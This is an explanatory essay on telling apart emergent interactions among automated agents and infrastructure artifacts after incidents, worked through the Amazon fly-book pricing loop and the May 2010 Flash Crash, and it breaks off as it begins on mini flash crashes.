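# Telling emergent agent interaction apart from infrastructure artifacts after incidents

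## Emergent interaction, infrastructure artifacts and how causes are tested

Incident attribution means establishing what caused a failure. Air-accident investigators, financial regulators and grid operators have done it for decades. It is harder when many automated actors share one system and the whole failure takes minutes or less. There are then usually two competing explanations. One is that the programs together caused the failure, each reacting reasonably enough to the others. The other is that a particular rule, bug or setting of the system caused it, and almost any set of programs would have run into the same problem. The same question now arises for AI agents, which write code, place orders and exchange messages with little supervision.

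### Four explanations

An *agent* is any person or program that chooses actions based on what it observes, and an *AI agent* is one driven by an AI model. An *emergent interaction* is an outcome that agents produce by reacting to one another and that none would produce alone. An *infrastructure artifact* is an outcome caused by a rule, bug, setting or capacity limit of the system the agents act on.

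"Emergent" also has a looser meaning. Mogul, in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, applies it to behavior that people cannot easily predict from the parts of a system. Rushby, in *Emergent Misbehavior*, asked whether such failures are emergent "or just unexpected", and answered that they are probably just unexpected. That is a fair complaint about the looser meaning, which makes emergence depend on how well somebody understood the system beforehand. The definition above avoids this problem because an interaction still counts as one after someone has worked out the algebra.

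The words "reacting to one another" also exclude a common case that looks like interaction, in which agents act alike because they follow the same signal with similar strategies. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that many agents may sell at the same moment for this reason, and that the danger grows if a handful of AI models make the decisions for a vast number of seemingly separate agents. These agents need not be responding to one another. In practice, a shared response can quickly turn into interaction, because a wave of selling moves the price, which is often the next signal the agents follow.

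Investigators tend to forget two other explanations, measurement artifacts and direct human action, probably because both main accounts assume that the event was real and that machines caused it. A *measurement artifact* is an apparent event that comes from how data was recorded or computed. For example, if two servers' clocks are two seconds apart, a merged log may show an answer arriving before its question. Direct human action means that a person typed the command, wrote the message or told the agent what to do.

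People also start many failures that machines then sustain. Huang, Magnusson and colleagues (2022), in *Metastable Failures in the Wild*, studied 22 severe computer outages at 11 organizations. They attributed about 45% of the starting events to engineers' errors, a category that included faulty configuration changes, faulty code releases and previously unnoticed bugs.

### How a disturbance grows

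A *trigger* is the event that starts an incident. An *amplifier* is a process that makes the resulting disturbance larger. The most important amplifier is the *feedback loop*, in which a system's output becomes part of its input. A feedback loop can also damp a disturbance, as a thermostat does.

Outages often involve a loop that engineers call a retry storm. *Characterizing Metastable Faults and Failures* (Farahbakhsh, Lu and colleagues, 2026) presents a small model of one, in which a server can answer 35 requests per time step and clients send 30. The client side resends any unanswered request every four steps. The server recovers from a mild surge in demand, but a larger surge leaves so many requests waiting that repeats fill the queue. The server then wastes capacity answering repeats of requests it has already served, and the backlog keeps growing even after demand falls back to 30.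 Twenty requests that stay unanswered generate five repeats per step, which is enough to use up the server's spare capacity.

The surge is the trigger here, and the repetition is the amplifier. Failures that outlast their trigger are called metastable. Retries sustained more than half of the outages that Huang and colleagues studied, and nearly half of the outages had more than one trigger. *Metastable failures in distributed systems* (Bronson et al., 2021), which introduced the idea, locates the root cause in the feedback loop that sustains the failure rather than in the trigger, because "many triggers can lead to the same failure state" (quoted in Brooker, 2021). Removing one trigger therefore leaves the system exposed to others.

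Loops can also occur without agents reacting to one another. LibreTexts' *War Stories*, a textbook chapter, describes a network in which somebody disconnects a cable and leaves an open end. A message addressed to every machine travels up to the top of the network and back down, bounces off the open end, and returns looking like a new message. It then goes round again, as fast as the network can carry it. Each machine only forwards what arrives, by a fixed rule, so the loop is entirely an infrastructure artifact.

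People can also mistake a *race condition* for interaction, because it too needs two parties. In a race condition, the result depends on which of two processes finishes first. Suppose an account holds $100 and two programs each try to pay out $80. If both read the balance before either records its payment, both payments go through and the account is overdrawn. Neither program reacted to the other; the fault is in the system that let both read the balance before either recorded its payment. The term "emergent behavior" doesn't reliably distinguish the two, since developers at the software company Silicon Chalk, writing in ACM Queue, used it for what makes programs with several simultaneous threads so difficult to write.

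### The $23 million book

In the spring of 2011, a researcher in Michael Eisen's biology laboratory went to Amazon to buy *The Making of a Fly*, Peter Lawrence's 1992 book on developmental biology. The book was out of print, and Amazon listed 15 used copies from $35.54 and two new ones, the cheaper at $1,730,045.91. Eisen (2011) writes in *Amazon's $23,698,655.93 book about flies* that he first suspected a joke by a graduate student, which would have been direct human action. The next day, both prices had risen to nearly $2.8 million.

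Eisen kept reloading the page until he had the pattern. Once a day a seller called profnath set its price at 0.9983 times the price of its rival, bordeebook. Some hours later bordeebook moved to 1.270589 times profnath's new price. If *b* is bordeebook's price, one full round gives

new *b* = 1.270589 × 0.9983 × old *b* ≈ 1.2684 × old *b*

so the price rose by about 27% every round. Neither rule is faulty alone. Against a rival who stays at $100, profnath's rule gives $99.83 and stops there, and bordeebook's gives $127.06 and stops there. Put together they have no resting point, because the product of the two multipliers is greater than 1. With a bordeebook multiplier below about 1.0017 (that is, 1 divided by 0.9983) the same two programs would have walked the price down instead.

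Anyone can check this against the published prices. Gawker's *Why Amazon Charged $23,698,655.93 for a Genetics Textbook* gives the other price from the day of the discovery as $2,198,177.95, which is 1.270589 times profnath's. Two rounds of the formula from there give $3,536,675.16, and Eisen saw $3,536,675.57 at the end of the next day. Ten rounds give about $23,698,697, which is $41 above the April 18 peak of $23,698,655.93. Ten rounds also fit the dates in January Magazine's *The 23 Million Dollar Book* (2011), which cites CNN in reporting that Eisen watched the prices from April 8 to 18.

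The end of the episode provided a further test, because one price changed for an outside reason and the other followed at the known ratio. On April 19 profnath's price dropped to $106.23. According to The Scholarly Kitchen's *Algorithmic Pricing on Amazon* (2011), the seller had noticed. Soon afterwards bordeebook's price went to $134.97, again 1.27059 times profnath's.

So a public record of prices was enough to establish an emergent interaction, without source code, internal logs or help from either seller. The record does not show how the climb began, although if both copies had started near $100, it would have taken about 41 rounds, or six weeks at one a day, to reach the first price Eisen saw. It also does not show why anyone would price a book 27% above the competition. Eisen guessed that bordeebook did not own a copy and needed a margin to buy one if an order came in. Ready-made tools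 for such rules existed. *Sellers on Amazon use automatic tools which pushed a book on flies* (Hern, 2012) quotes a Financial Times report that third-party software let sellers keep their prices, for example, always $1 below their rivals'. The attribution does not depend on any of these details. The case was unusually easy because it involved two fixed rules, one channel between them and a complete record.

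### How a large order moves a price

On a stock exchange, thousands of agents react to each other through an *order book*, the list of standing offers to buy and sell at each price. In Ramlal's example, buyers are offering to take 10 shares at $99.99 and another 20 at $99.98, while sellers want $100.01 or more. Someone then sends an order to sell 15 shares immediately, at whatever price is available. Ten sell at $99.99 and five at $99.98. The best price a seller can get is now a cent lower, and buyers' offers for only 15 shares remain. An order to sell 30 would have emptied the buying side, and the next seller would have had no buyer until somebody made a new offer.

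Traders call this walking the book. To avoid it, they split large orders into small pieces and spread them over time, as *Order Flows and Limit Order Book Resiliency on the Meso-Scale* (2017) describes. A given order moves the price less when the book is deeper, meaning that it holds a larger volume of standing offers, as The Block's *What is order book depth and why does it matter?* explains.

One large sell order in a thin book can therefore push the price down a long way without any agent reacting to another. The fall that follows may well come from interaction, as other agents see the lower price and sell or withdraw their offers to buy, leaving the book even thinner for the next order. Much of the argument over the US share crash of May 6, 2010 is about how to separate these two parts of the fall.

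### The but-for test

A *but-for cause* is a factor without which the incident would not have happened. To test for one, an investigator removes the factor, leaves everything else unchanged, and checks whether the incident still occurs. If profnath's price is frozen, bordeebook's price moves once and then stops. The same happens to profnath's price if bordeebook's is frozen, so both pricing rules are but-for causes.

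Eisen noted that neither program had a sanity check on its own prices. A price ceiling in either program, or on Amazon's site, would have ended the climb early, so the missing ceiling is also a but-for cause of the $23 million price. Almost every incident has a missing safeguard somewhere, and each one counts as a cause under the but-for test. Lawyers encountered this problem long ago. Gardner describes a legal inquiry in two stages. The first uses counterfactuals to isolate contributions ("cause-in-fact"), and the second limits how far responsibility extends ("proximate cause").

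Investigators also need to find out what would have happened if a suspected cause had been different. With two known multipliers, they can work this out using algebra. In other cases they may have a *trace*, the time-ordered record of what an agent received, produced and did. If the trace is good enough, they can attempt a *replay*, running the recorded incident again with one element changed. Sometimes they get a *natural experiment*, an unplanned change that affects one suspected cause and leaves the others alone, much as profnath's price cut did. These methods differ a good deal in how much they prove.

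### When two causes multiply each other

Many incidents require both an agent's behavior and a property of the system. Klein, Metzler and Bar-Yam (2005), in *Handling emergent resource use oscillations*, examined one such pattern, in which programs choose among shared resources using status reports that arrive late. Each program picks whatever looked idle a moment ago, so they all arrive together and then all leave together. This pattern results from locally reasonable choices by the programs combined with a delay in the system.

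An invented example shows what this does to the but-for test. Suppose a trading venue can run with a safe rule or a risky one, and that the agents on it can be slow or highly reactive. The losses on a bad day, in millions of dollars, are these:

| | Safe rule | Risky rule |
|---|---|---|
| Slow agents | 2 | 4 |
| Reactive agents | 3 | 40 |

On the bad day, the agents were reactive, the risky rule was in force, and the loss was 40. With slow agents the loss would have been 4, so the agents' reactivity accounts for 36. With the safe rule it would have been 3, so the rule accounts for 37. The venue's lawyers can truthfully say that the agents caused nearly all of the loss, and the agents' owners can truthfully say the same of the rule. Yet 36 and 37 add up to 73, while the loss exceeded the ordinary 2 by only 38. There is no single answer here to which one caused the loss, and more data would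 not supply one, because all four numbers are already known.

The double counting comes from the *interaction term*, the part of the loss that appears only when both factors are present. Reactive agents alone add 1 and the risky rule alone adds 2, which leaves an interaction term of 40 − 3 − 4 + 2 = 35. Each side's lawyers blame the other side for all 35. The geneticist Lewontin held that when causes interact, it is conceptually impossible to say how much of a single event each caused. If two men lay bricks, we can count each man's bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, it is absurd to ask how much of the wall each contributed.

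People still have to divide bills, and they usually use the *Shapley value*, from cooperative game theory. This method adds the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and gives each factor the average of what it added. The example has only two orders. The agents add 1 if they come first and 36 if they come second, an average of 18.5. The rule adds 2 if it comes first and 37 if it comes second, an average of 19.5. The two shares sum to the total of 38.

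The split amounts to halving the 35, a convention that nothing about the incident requires. Dehez and Ferey (2024), in *How to Share Joint Liability*, call a division of damages acceptable if no group of wrongdoers can object to it, and show that every acceptable division corresponds to a Shapley value with some choice of weights. If each side must bear at least what it would have caused alone, the agents' share in the example can be anything from 1 to 36. The weights must come from another source, such as a judgment about who behaved worse. Ferey and Dehez (2016), in *Multiple Causation, Apportionment, and the Shapley Value*, find this arrangement in an American restatement of tort law, which apportions damages first by causation and then by responsibility.

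The same choice can be harder to notice in a more technical method. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) simulates a clinician and an AI assistant treating a patient with sepsis. The treatment failed, but it would have had an estimated 82% chance of success if the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10. The paper attributes 45.6% of that effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to the patient's changed condition. This is close to a split between agents and infrastructure, but the formula measures the agents' share without the direct change to the patient's condition, and the patient's share with the agents already responding. Any interaction between the two is therefore counted in the patient's share. Measuring in the same order for the trading table would give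 1 to the agents and 37 to the rule.

Triantafyllou and colleagues also acknowledge that several models can fit the same observations and still disagree about what would have happened otherwise. The percentages therefore depend on assumptions that investigators cannot confirm from the record. The trading example gives all four losses, but after a real incident investigators know only the loss that occurred, 40, and have to estimate the other three.

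The but-for test can also fail in the opposite direction. If the table instead showed a loss of 40 for reactive agents alone, for the risky rule alone and for both together, removing either factor would save nothing, so the test would find no cause. Philosophers call this overdetermination. As Andreas and Guenther (2022) explain, more sophisticated tests handle it by checking whether a factor would have made the difference if the other had been absent. Both factors then count as causes, and the Shapley value assigns 19 to each.

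### What changes with the answer

People choose what to repair based on the diagnosis. An emergent interaction suggests changing the agents or reducing their number, while an infrastructure artifact suggests changing a rule. Farahbakhsh and colleagues compare all three repairs for the retry storm. The standard response is to turn some clients away, which reduces the number of requests but leaves clients unhappy. Making clients wait longer after each failed attempt ends the failure but slows the answers. Changing the server's scheduling rule so that it handles original requests before repeats can also end the failure, without the extra delay. Farahbakhsh and colleagues prefer this change to the server, which an investigator who stopped at "too much traffic" would have missed.

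Where both factors are necessary, as in the first version of the trading table, removing either one prevents nearly all of the loss. Investigators then don't need to divide the blame and can ask which factor is cheaper to change and who can change it. One operator usually controls the rule, while the agents may have hundreds of owners. With a plain infrastructure artifact, only changing the infrastructure helps. If the risky rule causes a loss of 40 whether the agents are slow or fast, slowing them down is expensive and prevents none of the loss. Huang and colleagues warn that engineers who change code and settings without understanding the loop can aggravate the problem and set up later incidents.

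## The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

On the afternoon of May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of 30 large US companies, lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes and regained nearly all of them over the next fifteen. No news explained either move. Over the next six years, officials and outside researchers blamed a typing error, a mutual fund group, high-speed traders, overloaded data feeds and a man trading from London. Some of these explanations failed, but several can all be true because they concern different stages of the fall.

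### From 2:32 to 3:08

The fall began in the E-mini, a futures contract worth $50 times the S&P 500 share index, or roughly $55,000 that day. Investors use it to bet on the whole US share market or to protect themselves against a drop. The E-mini trades only on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME), which is electronic. SPY, a fund that trades on the share exchanges, tracks the same index, so the two prices should move together.

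Traders were nervous all day about the European debt crisis, and buyers were pulling back. Bids for E-mini contracts across all prices totaled about 100,000 contracts in the morning and fewer than 50,000 by mid-afternoon, according to *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (Berman, 2010), a speech by an official who worked on the investigation.

At 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a large investor began selling 75,000 E-minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to protect shares it owned. According to the final official report, which Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote in *The Flash Crash*, the investor used an algorithm set to sell 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, with no limit on price or time. Officials did not name the seller, but CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) noted that other reports had widely identified it as Waddell & Reed, an asset manager in Kansas.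 A draft paper by Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin (2016), also called *The Flash Crash*, supplies many of the exact times below.

| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:32 | The algorithm starts selling |
| 2:40 | Buyers' offers in the E-mini are down to about 15,000 contracts |
| 2:41 to 2:42 | The steep fall begins |
| 2:42:45 | Some reports of SPY trades start to arrive late |
| 2:44:27 | E-mini and SPY prices come apart |
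| 2:45:28 | CME's system halts E-mini trading, with offers for about 1,000 contracts left |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes |
| about 2:45:48 | Prices turn clearly upward |
| 2:46:18 | The late SPY reports start to carry a warning label |
| 2:51 | The algorithm finishes selling |
| 2:53:33 | E-mini and SPY prices are back in line |
| 2:55 to 3:08 | The E-mini returns to about its earlier level (accounts differ on the minute) |

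CME's system halted trading automatically, as it does when it detects that waiting *stop orders* would move the E-mini more than six index points. Many investors leave these orders, which turn into orders to sell once the price falls to a set level, and one can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. For five seconds, traders could enter and cancel orders but no trades took place. The market then reopened with an auction.

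Many individual shares fell furthest after the halt. Accenture went from $39.98 at 2:46 to one cent at 2:49, and was back at $39.51 by 2:50. Exchanges required some firms to keep offers to buy and sell on display, and a firm that did not want to trade could comply with a *stub quote*, an offer at an absurd price. Once the real offers to buy had gone, an order to sell at any price could be filled by a stub quote. The one-cent price was therefore an infrastructure artifact, although the quoting rule doesn't explain why the real offers had disappeared.

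### The mistyped order

The first popular explanation was a mistyped order, perhaps in shares of Procter & Gamble. But the E-mini had already fallen by the time Procter & Gamble plunged, so an error in that stock could not have started the fall. A single mistaken order would also more likely have caused one sudden drop. According to Berman, the stock was down 23% in one minute and 36% in the next, and almost 500,000 shares changed hands in the minute of the low.

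Twelve days after the crash, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates futures, and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates shares, issued a joint staff report, *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). Staff had found no evidence of a mistyped order, hacking or terrorism, though they could not completely rule these out. They listed six working hypotheses, one of which was that the exchanges' different safeguards had worked against each other. For example, the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) slowed trading in a share whose price moved too fast, while other exchanges carried on as normal. Two exchanges had also stopped sending orders to NYSE's sister exchange, NYSE Arca, which was slow to respond.

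Staff already knew about the 75,000 contracts but did not blame the order. Berman later explained that the seller had sold about half of the contracts after 2:45, while the price was rising.

SEC teams of 20 or more people then spent the summer interviewing trading firms. The teams expected to hear a lot about the exchanges' conflicting safeguards, but the firms said these had caused few problems. The firms had stopped trading because prices were moving too fast, because they had reached their own limits on risk and losses, or because they suspected the prices on their screens were wrong. This was good evidence against the safeguards hypothesis because it came from the firms that had withdrawn their offers.

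### Nanex and the delayed quotes

Nanex, a small company that sells market data, developed a different explanation that summer. It found that the NYSE's quotes, the exchange's current best prices to buy and sell, had reached the public feed late. Chief Investment Officer's *NYSE Confirms Price Reporting Delays That Contributed to the Flash Crash* gives Nanex's figure as up to 24 seconds, while Nanex later wrote of delays of more than 30 seconds. The NYSE confirmed that there had been delays.

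The delay was hard to spot because the exchange time-stamped quotes only when they left the queue, as Nanex explained in a passage that appears in Yarchive's *So that's what caused that "flash crash"*. A quote that was 20 seconds old therefore looked new to trading programs and to any investigator who trusted the time stamps.

Nanex also argued that the overload was deliberate. *HFT quote bombardment blamed for flash crash in May* describes Nanex's accusation that high-frequency trading firms, which trade by computer within fractions of a second, had tried to overwhelm the market's systems with messages, a practice known as quote stuffing.

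There is much better evidence for the delay than for the motive. Berman said the official analysis did not support the view that high-frequency traders had directly caused the crash, perhaps through quote stuffing. Some firms had noticed delays in the public feed, but most of those providing offers in individual shares bought faster data directly from the exchanges.

Later work also weakens the case that heavy message traffic caused the crash, at least in futures. Aldrich and colleagues compared May 6 with August 9, 2011, when CME handled its highest daily number of messages ever. Message rates were similar on the two afternoons, and the largest sustained spike came on the 2011 date, yet trading that day stayed orderly. They also measured how quickly offers in SPY on the Nasdaq exchange changed after a price move in Chicago. Until the halt, the response began after the usual seven or eight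 milliseconds, so the connection between the two markets was working throughout the decline. These findings don't rule out trouble at the NYSE, whose feed Nanex had studied.

### The large sell order

The final staff report came out on September 30, 2010, according to the CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events*, and it focused mainly on the sale of the 75,000 contracts. The first buyers were high-frequency traders and other short-term traders, investors who wanted to hold the contracts, and arbitrageurs, who bought E-minis and sold SPY or the underlying shares. The short-term traders soon wanted to sell again, but too few buyers wanted to hold the contracts.

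CFTC and SEC staff also found that in the 14 seconds before the halt, high-frequency traders exchanged more than 27,000 contracts but increased their combined holdings by only about 200. Staff called this the "hot potato" effect because the firms were mostly passing the same contracts among themselves.

The passing around mattered because of the 9% rule. The algorithm used volume to judge how much the market could absorb, but volume also goes up when traders resell what the algorithm has just sold them. Suppose other traders would exchange *B* contracts a minute anyway, and each contract the algorithm sells changes hands *n* times, including the first sale. If it sold *S* contracts last minute, then this minute it sells

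0.09 × (*B* + *nS*)

When nobody resells, *n* is 1 and the algorithm's sales settle at about 10% of *B*. If each contract changes hands five times, they settle at about 16% of *B*, which is roughly 65% faster, with no more real buyers than before. If each changes hands more than about 11 times, sales never settle and keep growing, much as the two booksellers' prices did on Amazon. These values of *n* are invented, but they illustrate how a rule meant to keep an order from overwhelming the market could instead help it do so.

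Waddell & Reed disputed the diagnosis, arguing in a statement in FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* that the market normally absorbed trades of this size easily and that the E-mini had risen during part of the company's selling. Both points have some support. CFTC and SEC staff had found that this trader and others had carried out hedges of similar size before. The algorithm sold about 35,000 contracts in the 13 minutes to 2:45 and the remaining 40,000 in the next six, so it sold more than twice as fast while the price was recovering as it had while the price was falling.

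That shows that the order alone was not enough to cause a crash, though the crash might not have happened without it. The order book was far thinner before the halt than during the recovery, so the order and the shortage of buyers may have multiplied each other's effect.

The algorithm's individual sales did not line up with all of the E-mini's price moves, which is more awkward for the official account. Berman acknowledged this and replied that the order had affected prices by changing how others traded, and that this change took several minutes to spread. That is plausible, but it makes the explanation harder to test, because an effect delayed by a few minutes can fit many price patterns.

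Aldrich and colleagues supported the official account with a simulation of two fast traders and a third agent that stood for everybody else. Once the price had dropped two steps, the fast traders accepted every existing offer to buy at the best price. None of 100 runs ended in a crash when the third agent took 80% of the turns, but 53 did when it took half. Making the third agent lean towards selling, as the large order did, raised the number of crashes from 0 to 2 in the first case and from 53 to 68 in the second. The order made crashes more likely, but the shortage of other traders made a bigger difference, at least in a model whose fast traders follow a made-up rule.

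### High-frequency traders

Kirilenko and colleagues studied the fast traders using CME's record of every E-mini trade from May 3 to 6, including account numbers. All four researchers had worked for the CFTC as employees or contractors. The official report drew partly on an early version of their paper, so the two do not independently confirm each other.

They sorted more than 15,000 accounts by behavior. They classed accounts that bought and sold all day but never held much as intermediaries, and called the 16 busiest "High Frequency Traders" and the rest "Market Makers". The high-frequency group never held more than about 4,000 contracts on any of the four days, and the market makers never held more than 1,500. During the fall, investors reducing their positions for the day sold about 34,000 more contracts than investors building up positions bought. The intermediaries could not have held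 that many, and arbitrageurs and similar traders bought most of the difference.

Kirilenko and colleagues mainly tested whether the high-frequency traders had started to behave differently. They measured how the group's holdings changed with the price, second by second, on the three ordinary days, and checked whether that relationship was different during the fall. They found no statistically significant change for the high-frequency traders, but they did find one for the market makers.

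This result does not rule out that high-frequency traders contributed to the crash. The two Amazon sellers' programs also behaved as they always did while their price climbed to $23 million. On a normal day, a fast trader who sells within seconds finds a buyer who wants to keep the contract, but on May 6 the buyer was often another fast trader. The high-frequency group also sold about 2,000 contracts aggressively shortly before the halt, as the price dropped further. In an earlier version, also titled *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Samadi and colleagues (2011) concluded that the group had not triggered the crash but had made it worse. The later finding is consistent with this, because traders can amplify a new shock without changing how they trade.

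The data record trades to the nearest second and leave out orders that never traded, so they cannot show who withdrew an offer. Kirilenko and colleagues also declined to draw causal conclusions from the relationship between holdings and prices, because each affects the other.

### When arbitrage stopped working

Arbitrageurs normally keep the prices of the E-mini and SPY together by buying whichever is cheaper and selling the other. This spreads heavy selling across both markets and gives a seller in Chicago indirect access to buyers of shares. Menkveld and Yueshen, in a working paper subtitled *A Cautionary Tale about Highly Fragmented Markets*, argued that this connection failed during the crash. They had order-book data at 25-millisecond intervals and Waddell & Reed's own trading records. According to Aldrich and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen put the failure at about 2:44:27, a minute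 before the halt, and the recovery at 2:53:33.

The private records also settled a smaller dispute, over whether the large seller sent orders that would trade immediately. According to Kirilenko and colleagues, Menkveld and Yueshen found that half of its sell orders were market orders, which trade at once. Nanex had argued that the seller only left offers for others to accept, in which case it could hardly have used up the buy orders in the book.

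Aldrich and colleagues suggest that traders left such easy profits alone because they could not take on larger positions. When prices move up and down, an arbitrageur's purchases and sales in each market roughly cancel out. On May 6 the price went only one way, so arbitrageurs kept buying E-minis and selling SPY until they reached the limits set by their clearing firms. This is a conjecture, but it fits the recovery. For about three minutes after 2:46:30, buyers of SPY paid more than the E-mini price, at times by five index points or more, and few traders took advantage of the gap.

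The failed connection cannot have triggered the steep fall, which had begun more than two minutes earlier. It would have made the last minute worse by leaving E-mini sellers with only the buyers in Chicago.

### The charges against Navinder Sarao

The trigger seemed settled until April 2015, when British police arrested Navinder Sarao, a futures trader in London. CAIA's *Authorities Offer Revisionism About Flash Crash* (2015) reports that the CFTC, in a complaint that a US court unsealed on April 21, accused him and his company of manipulating the E-mini market. Prosecutors also brought criminal charges. Sarao allegedly used *spoofing*, which means misleading others about supply or demand by placing orders one intends to cancel. His program typically placed 600 contracts for sale at each of the fourth to seventh best prices, 2,400 in all. As the market moved, the program repriced these orders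 so that they would not be filled.

The CFTC alleged that Sarao's orders on May 6 totaled between $170 million and more than $200 million, made up 20% to 29% of all offers to sell for a time, and nearly equaled all the offers to buy. Other traders' programs might have sold or withdrawn if they treated this as a sign of heavy selling to come.

Aldrich and colleagues tested the idea on the ten best prices on each side of the E-mini order book, with every change timestamped to the millisecond. They confirmed that offers to sell far exceeded offers to buy in the half hour before the crash. The excess was deep in the book, at the fifth price level and beyond, while the closest levels were roughly balanced. They then measured how an imbalance in one five-second period related to the price change in the next, using data from 34 days between April 2010 and August 2011, including May 6.

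An extra 2,400 contracts for sale at levels four to seven was associated with a price drop of 0.0135 basis points (hundredths of a percent). The E-mini fell about 500 basis points before the halt, roughly 37,000 times as much. The relationship also stopped being statistically significant when the researchers left out May 6. They point out that this would be expected if Sarao's program happened to be running on a day when the market fell for other reasons.

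Terrence Hendershott, the economist whose affidavit accompanied the CFTC's complaint, had found an effect of similar size across the whole book. The disagreement was about whether the effect was real and what could follow from it.

I expect an average over 34 mostly calm days to be a poor guide to a market that had lost nearly all its buyers.

Aldrich and colleagues accept part of this objection. They concede that some programs may have been watching for imbalances deep in the book, that those imbalances may have driven other traders away, and that nobody could disprove this afterwards. They still think it highly unlikely that Sarao caused the crash, because he had used similar methods on many other days without anything comparable happening. That argument has the same weakness as Waddell & Reed's. The spoofing was not enough by itself to cause a crash, but this one might still not have happened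 without it.

US sentencing guidelines for fraud count the financial harm that a defendant could reasonably have foreseen. Aldrich and colleagues argued that even if the crash would not have happened without Sarao, neither he nor anyone else could have foreseen it. Sarao pleaded guilty in 2016 to one count of wire fraud and one of spoofing, and in 2020 a judge in Chicago sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention. His plea did not establish that he had caused the crash, since spoofing is a crime whether or not the market collapses.

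### The late trade reports

While studying the order book, Aldrich and colleagues found a fault that earlier investigators had missed. US share trades appear on the *consolidated tape*, a public feed that combines reports from all the exchanges. Off-exchange trades, such as those inside a broker's own system, reach the tape through facilities of FINRA, the brokerage industry's regulator. Off-exchange trades made up 18% of SPY's volume that day.

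At 2:42:45, some of these off-exchange reports began to arrive late. In a falling market, a late report shows a price that is too high, so the tape alternated between the current price and an older one. Aldrich and colleagues estimated the delay by comparing when each price appeared in the FINRA reports with when SPY had traded at that price on Nasdaq. The delay grew steadily, reaching 90 seconds at 2:46:18. At that point the rules required firms to mark a trade as late, and the reports began to carry an "out of sequence" label. Until then, anyone reading the tape could have mistaken a price almost 90 seconds old for a current one.

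Flickering of this kind was otherwise extremely rare. Aldrich and colleagues counted the quarter-seconds in which reported SPY prices differed by more than 50 cents. They found 878 on May 6, all after the delay began, and no more than one on any of the other 33 days in their sample.

The flicker was a measurement artifact, because SPY's price was not really jumping up and down. It could still have had real effects if trading programs reacted to it. A program that receives two prices for the same fund may flag its data as faulty and withdraw its offers. On this account, buyers left the market because of the late reports and returned when the confusion ended. Alternatively, trading may have become so fast that some firms fell behind with their reports, making the delay only a symptom. Under both, the delay and the fall would grow together, so the public data could not distinguish the two explanations.

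The late reports cannot have triggered the crash, because the steep fall had started by about 2:42, before the first of them. Buy orders in the E-mini had already shrunk from 50,000 contracts to 15,000 by 2:40, so the late reports at most helped to remove the last 15,000.

The timing of the recovery fits the theory less well than Aldrich and colleagues suggest. They write in their introduction that the recovery started immediately after the late reports were labeled. But their detailed times put the upturn at about 2:45:48, half a minute before the label appeared, so the label can't have caused it. In later sections they rely instead on a pause of about five seconds in the late reports around the time of the upturn. Perhaps the CME halt let the reporting firms catch up, and the pause drew buyers back. But the reports remained unlabeled for some time afterwards while prices rose, so the confusion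 had not fully ended.

The SEC's interviews provide evidence both for and against the theory. Firms told Berman's colleagues that they could not tell whether the price moves were real or the result of a data problem, which is consistent with the theory. But most firms that provided offers in individual shares used the exchanges' own feeds, which do not carry off-exchange trades. The official analysis of shares could not have resolved the matter either, because staff mostly grouped their data by the minute. Staff had needed until mid-August just to assemble the data, and Berman cited this delay when arguing for a single audit trail across all markets.

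According to Aldrich and colleagues, the missing evidence is which feeds the trading programs relied on and what conditions made them withdraw or restore their offers. With those records, an investigator could compare programs that read the consolidated tape with similar programs that did not. The late reports were probably a cause if the programs reading the tape withdrew first or in larger numbers, and probably a symptom if both groups withdrew at the same moments and for the same recorded reasons. The trading firms hold this information and have good commercial reasons to keep it private.

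### Which explanations compete

The large order and Sarao's spoofing are competing explanations for what triggered the crash, but both may have contributed. Spoofing might have made buyers more cautious during the afternoon, and the order might then have overwhelmed those who remained. The evidence for the order is stronger. It produced the largest one-day change in any trader's E-mini position so far that year, it consisted of real sales, and there is a clear mechanism by which it could have exhausted the buyers. The estimated effect of the spoofing is tiny. Even so, nobody has rerun the afternoon without the order, and Aldrich and colleagues call the official account "sufficient" to explain the data, which does not prove that it is right.

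The explanations of how the fall grew are mostly compatible. High-frequency traders could have passed contracts among themselves while arbitrageurs reached their limits and other firms switched off their programs, and each of these would have made the others worse. The main disagreement is over why firms withdrew. Any one firm may have reacted either to fast price changes or to bad data, but both reasons could have applied across the market.

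The end of the fall is harder to explain than the official account implies. Staff credited the five-second halt and wrote that prices stabilized afterward, but Aldrich and colleagues found that prices kept falling for about 15 seconds after trading resumed. The halt may still have been necessary, since it interrupted the selling and gave buyers time to respond. Its effect is hard to isolate, however, because the system halts trading only when prices are already falling very fast, and such a fall might have been close to its end anyway.

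On the available evidence, the fall in the E-mini resulted from emergent interaction. The 9% rule was part of one trader's algorithm, and neither CME's rules nor any known fault in its systems produced the fall. The one-cent share prices that followed were an infrastructure artifact. In *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". That is right about the event as a whole, but some parts of it, such as the one-cent trades against stub quotes, did have a specific cause.

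Regulators acted before the remaining disputes were settled. Within months, the SEC approved a trial rule that paused trading in a stock whose price moved 10% or more within five minutes. Berman conceded that such measures treated the symptom, but they could limit the damage from another crash, whatever triggered it. FINRA cut the time within which a trade could be reported without being labeled late from 90 seconds to 30 in November 2010 and to 10 in 2013, years before Aldrich and colleagues asked whether unlabeled late reports had contributed to the crash.

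## The dispute over mini flash crashes in US shares

Mini flash crashes are much smaller and faster than the crash of May 2010, and each usually affects one share on one exchange. Three teams that worked on overlapping data reached three different conclusions about the cause, even though having thousands of cases should make it easier to find than the cause of the single crash in 2010.

All three used a definition from Nanex, the data company that blamed delayed quotes for the 2010 crash. Under this definition, a share's price has to move in the same direction at least ten times in a row, within 1.5 seconds, and by more than 0.8% in total. Upward moves count too, and researchers call them spikes.

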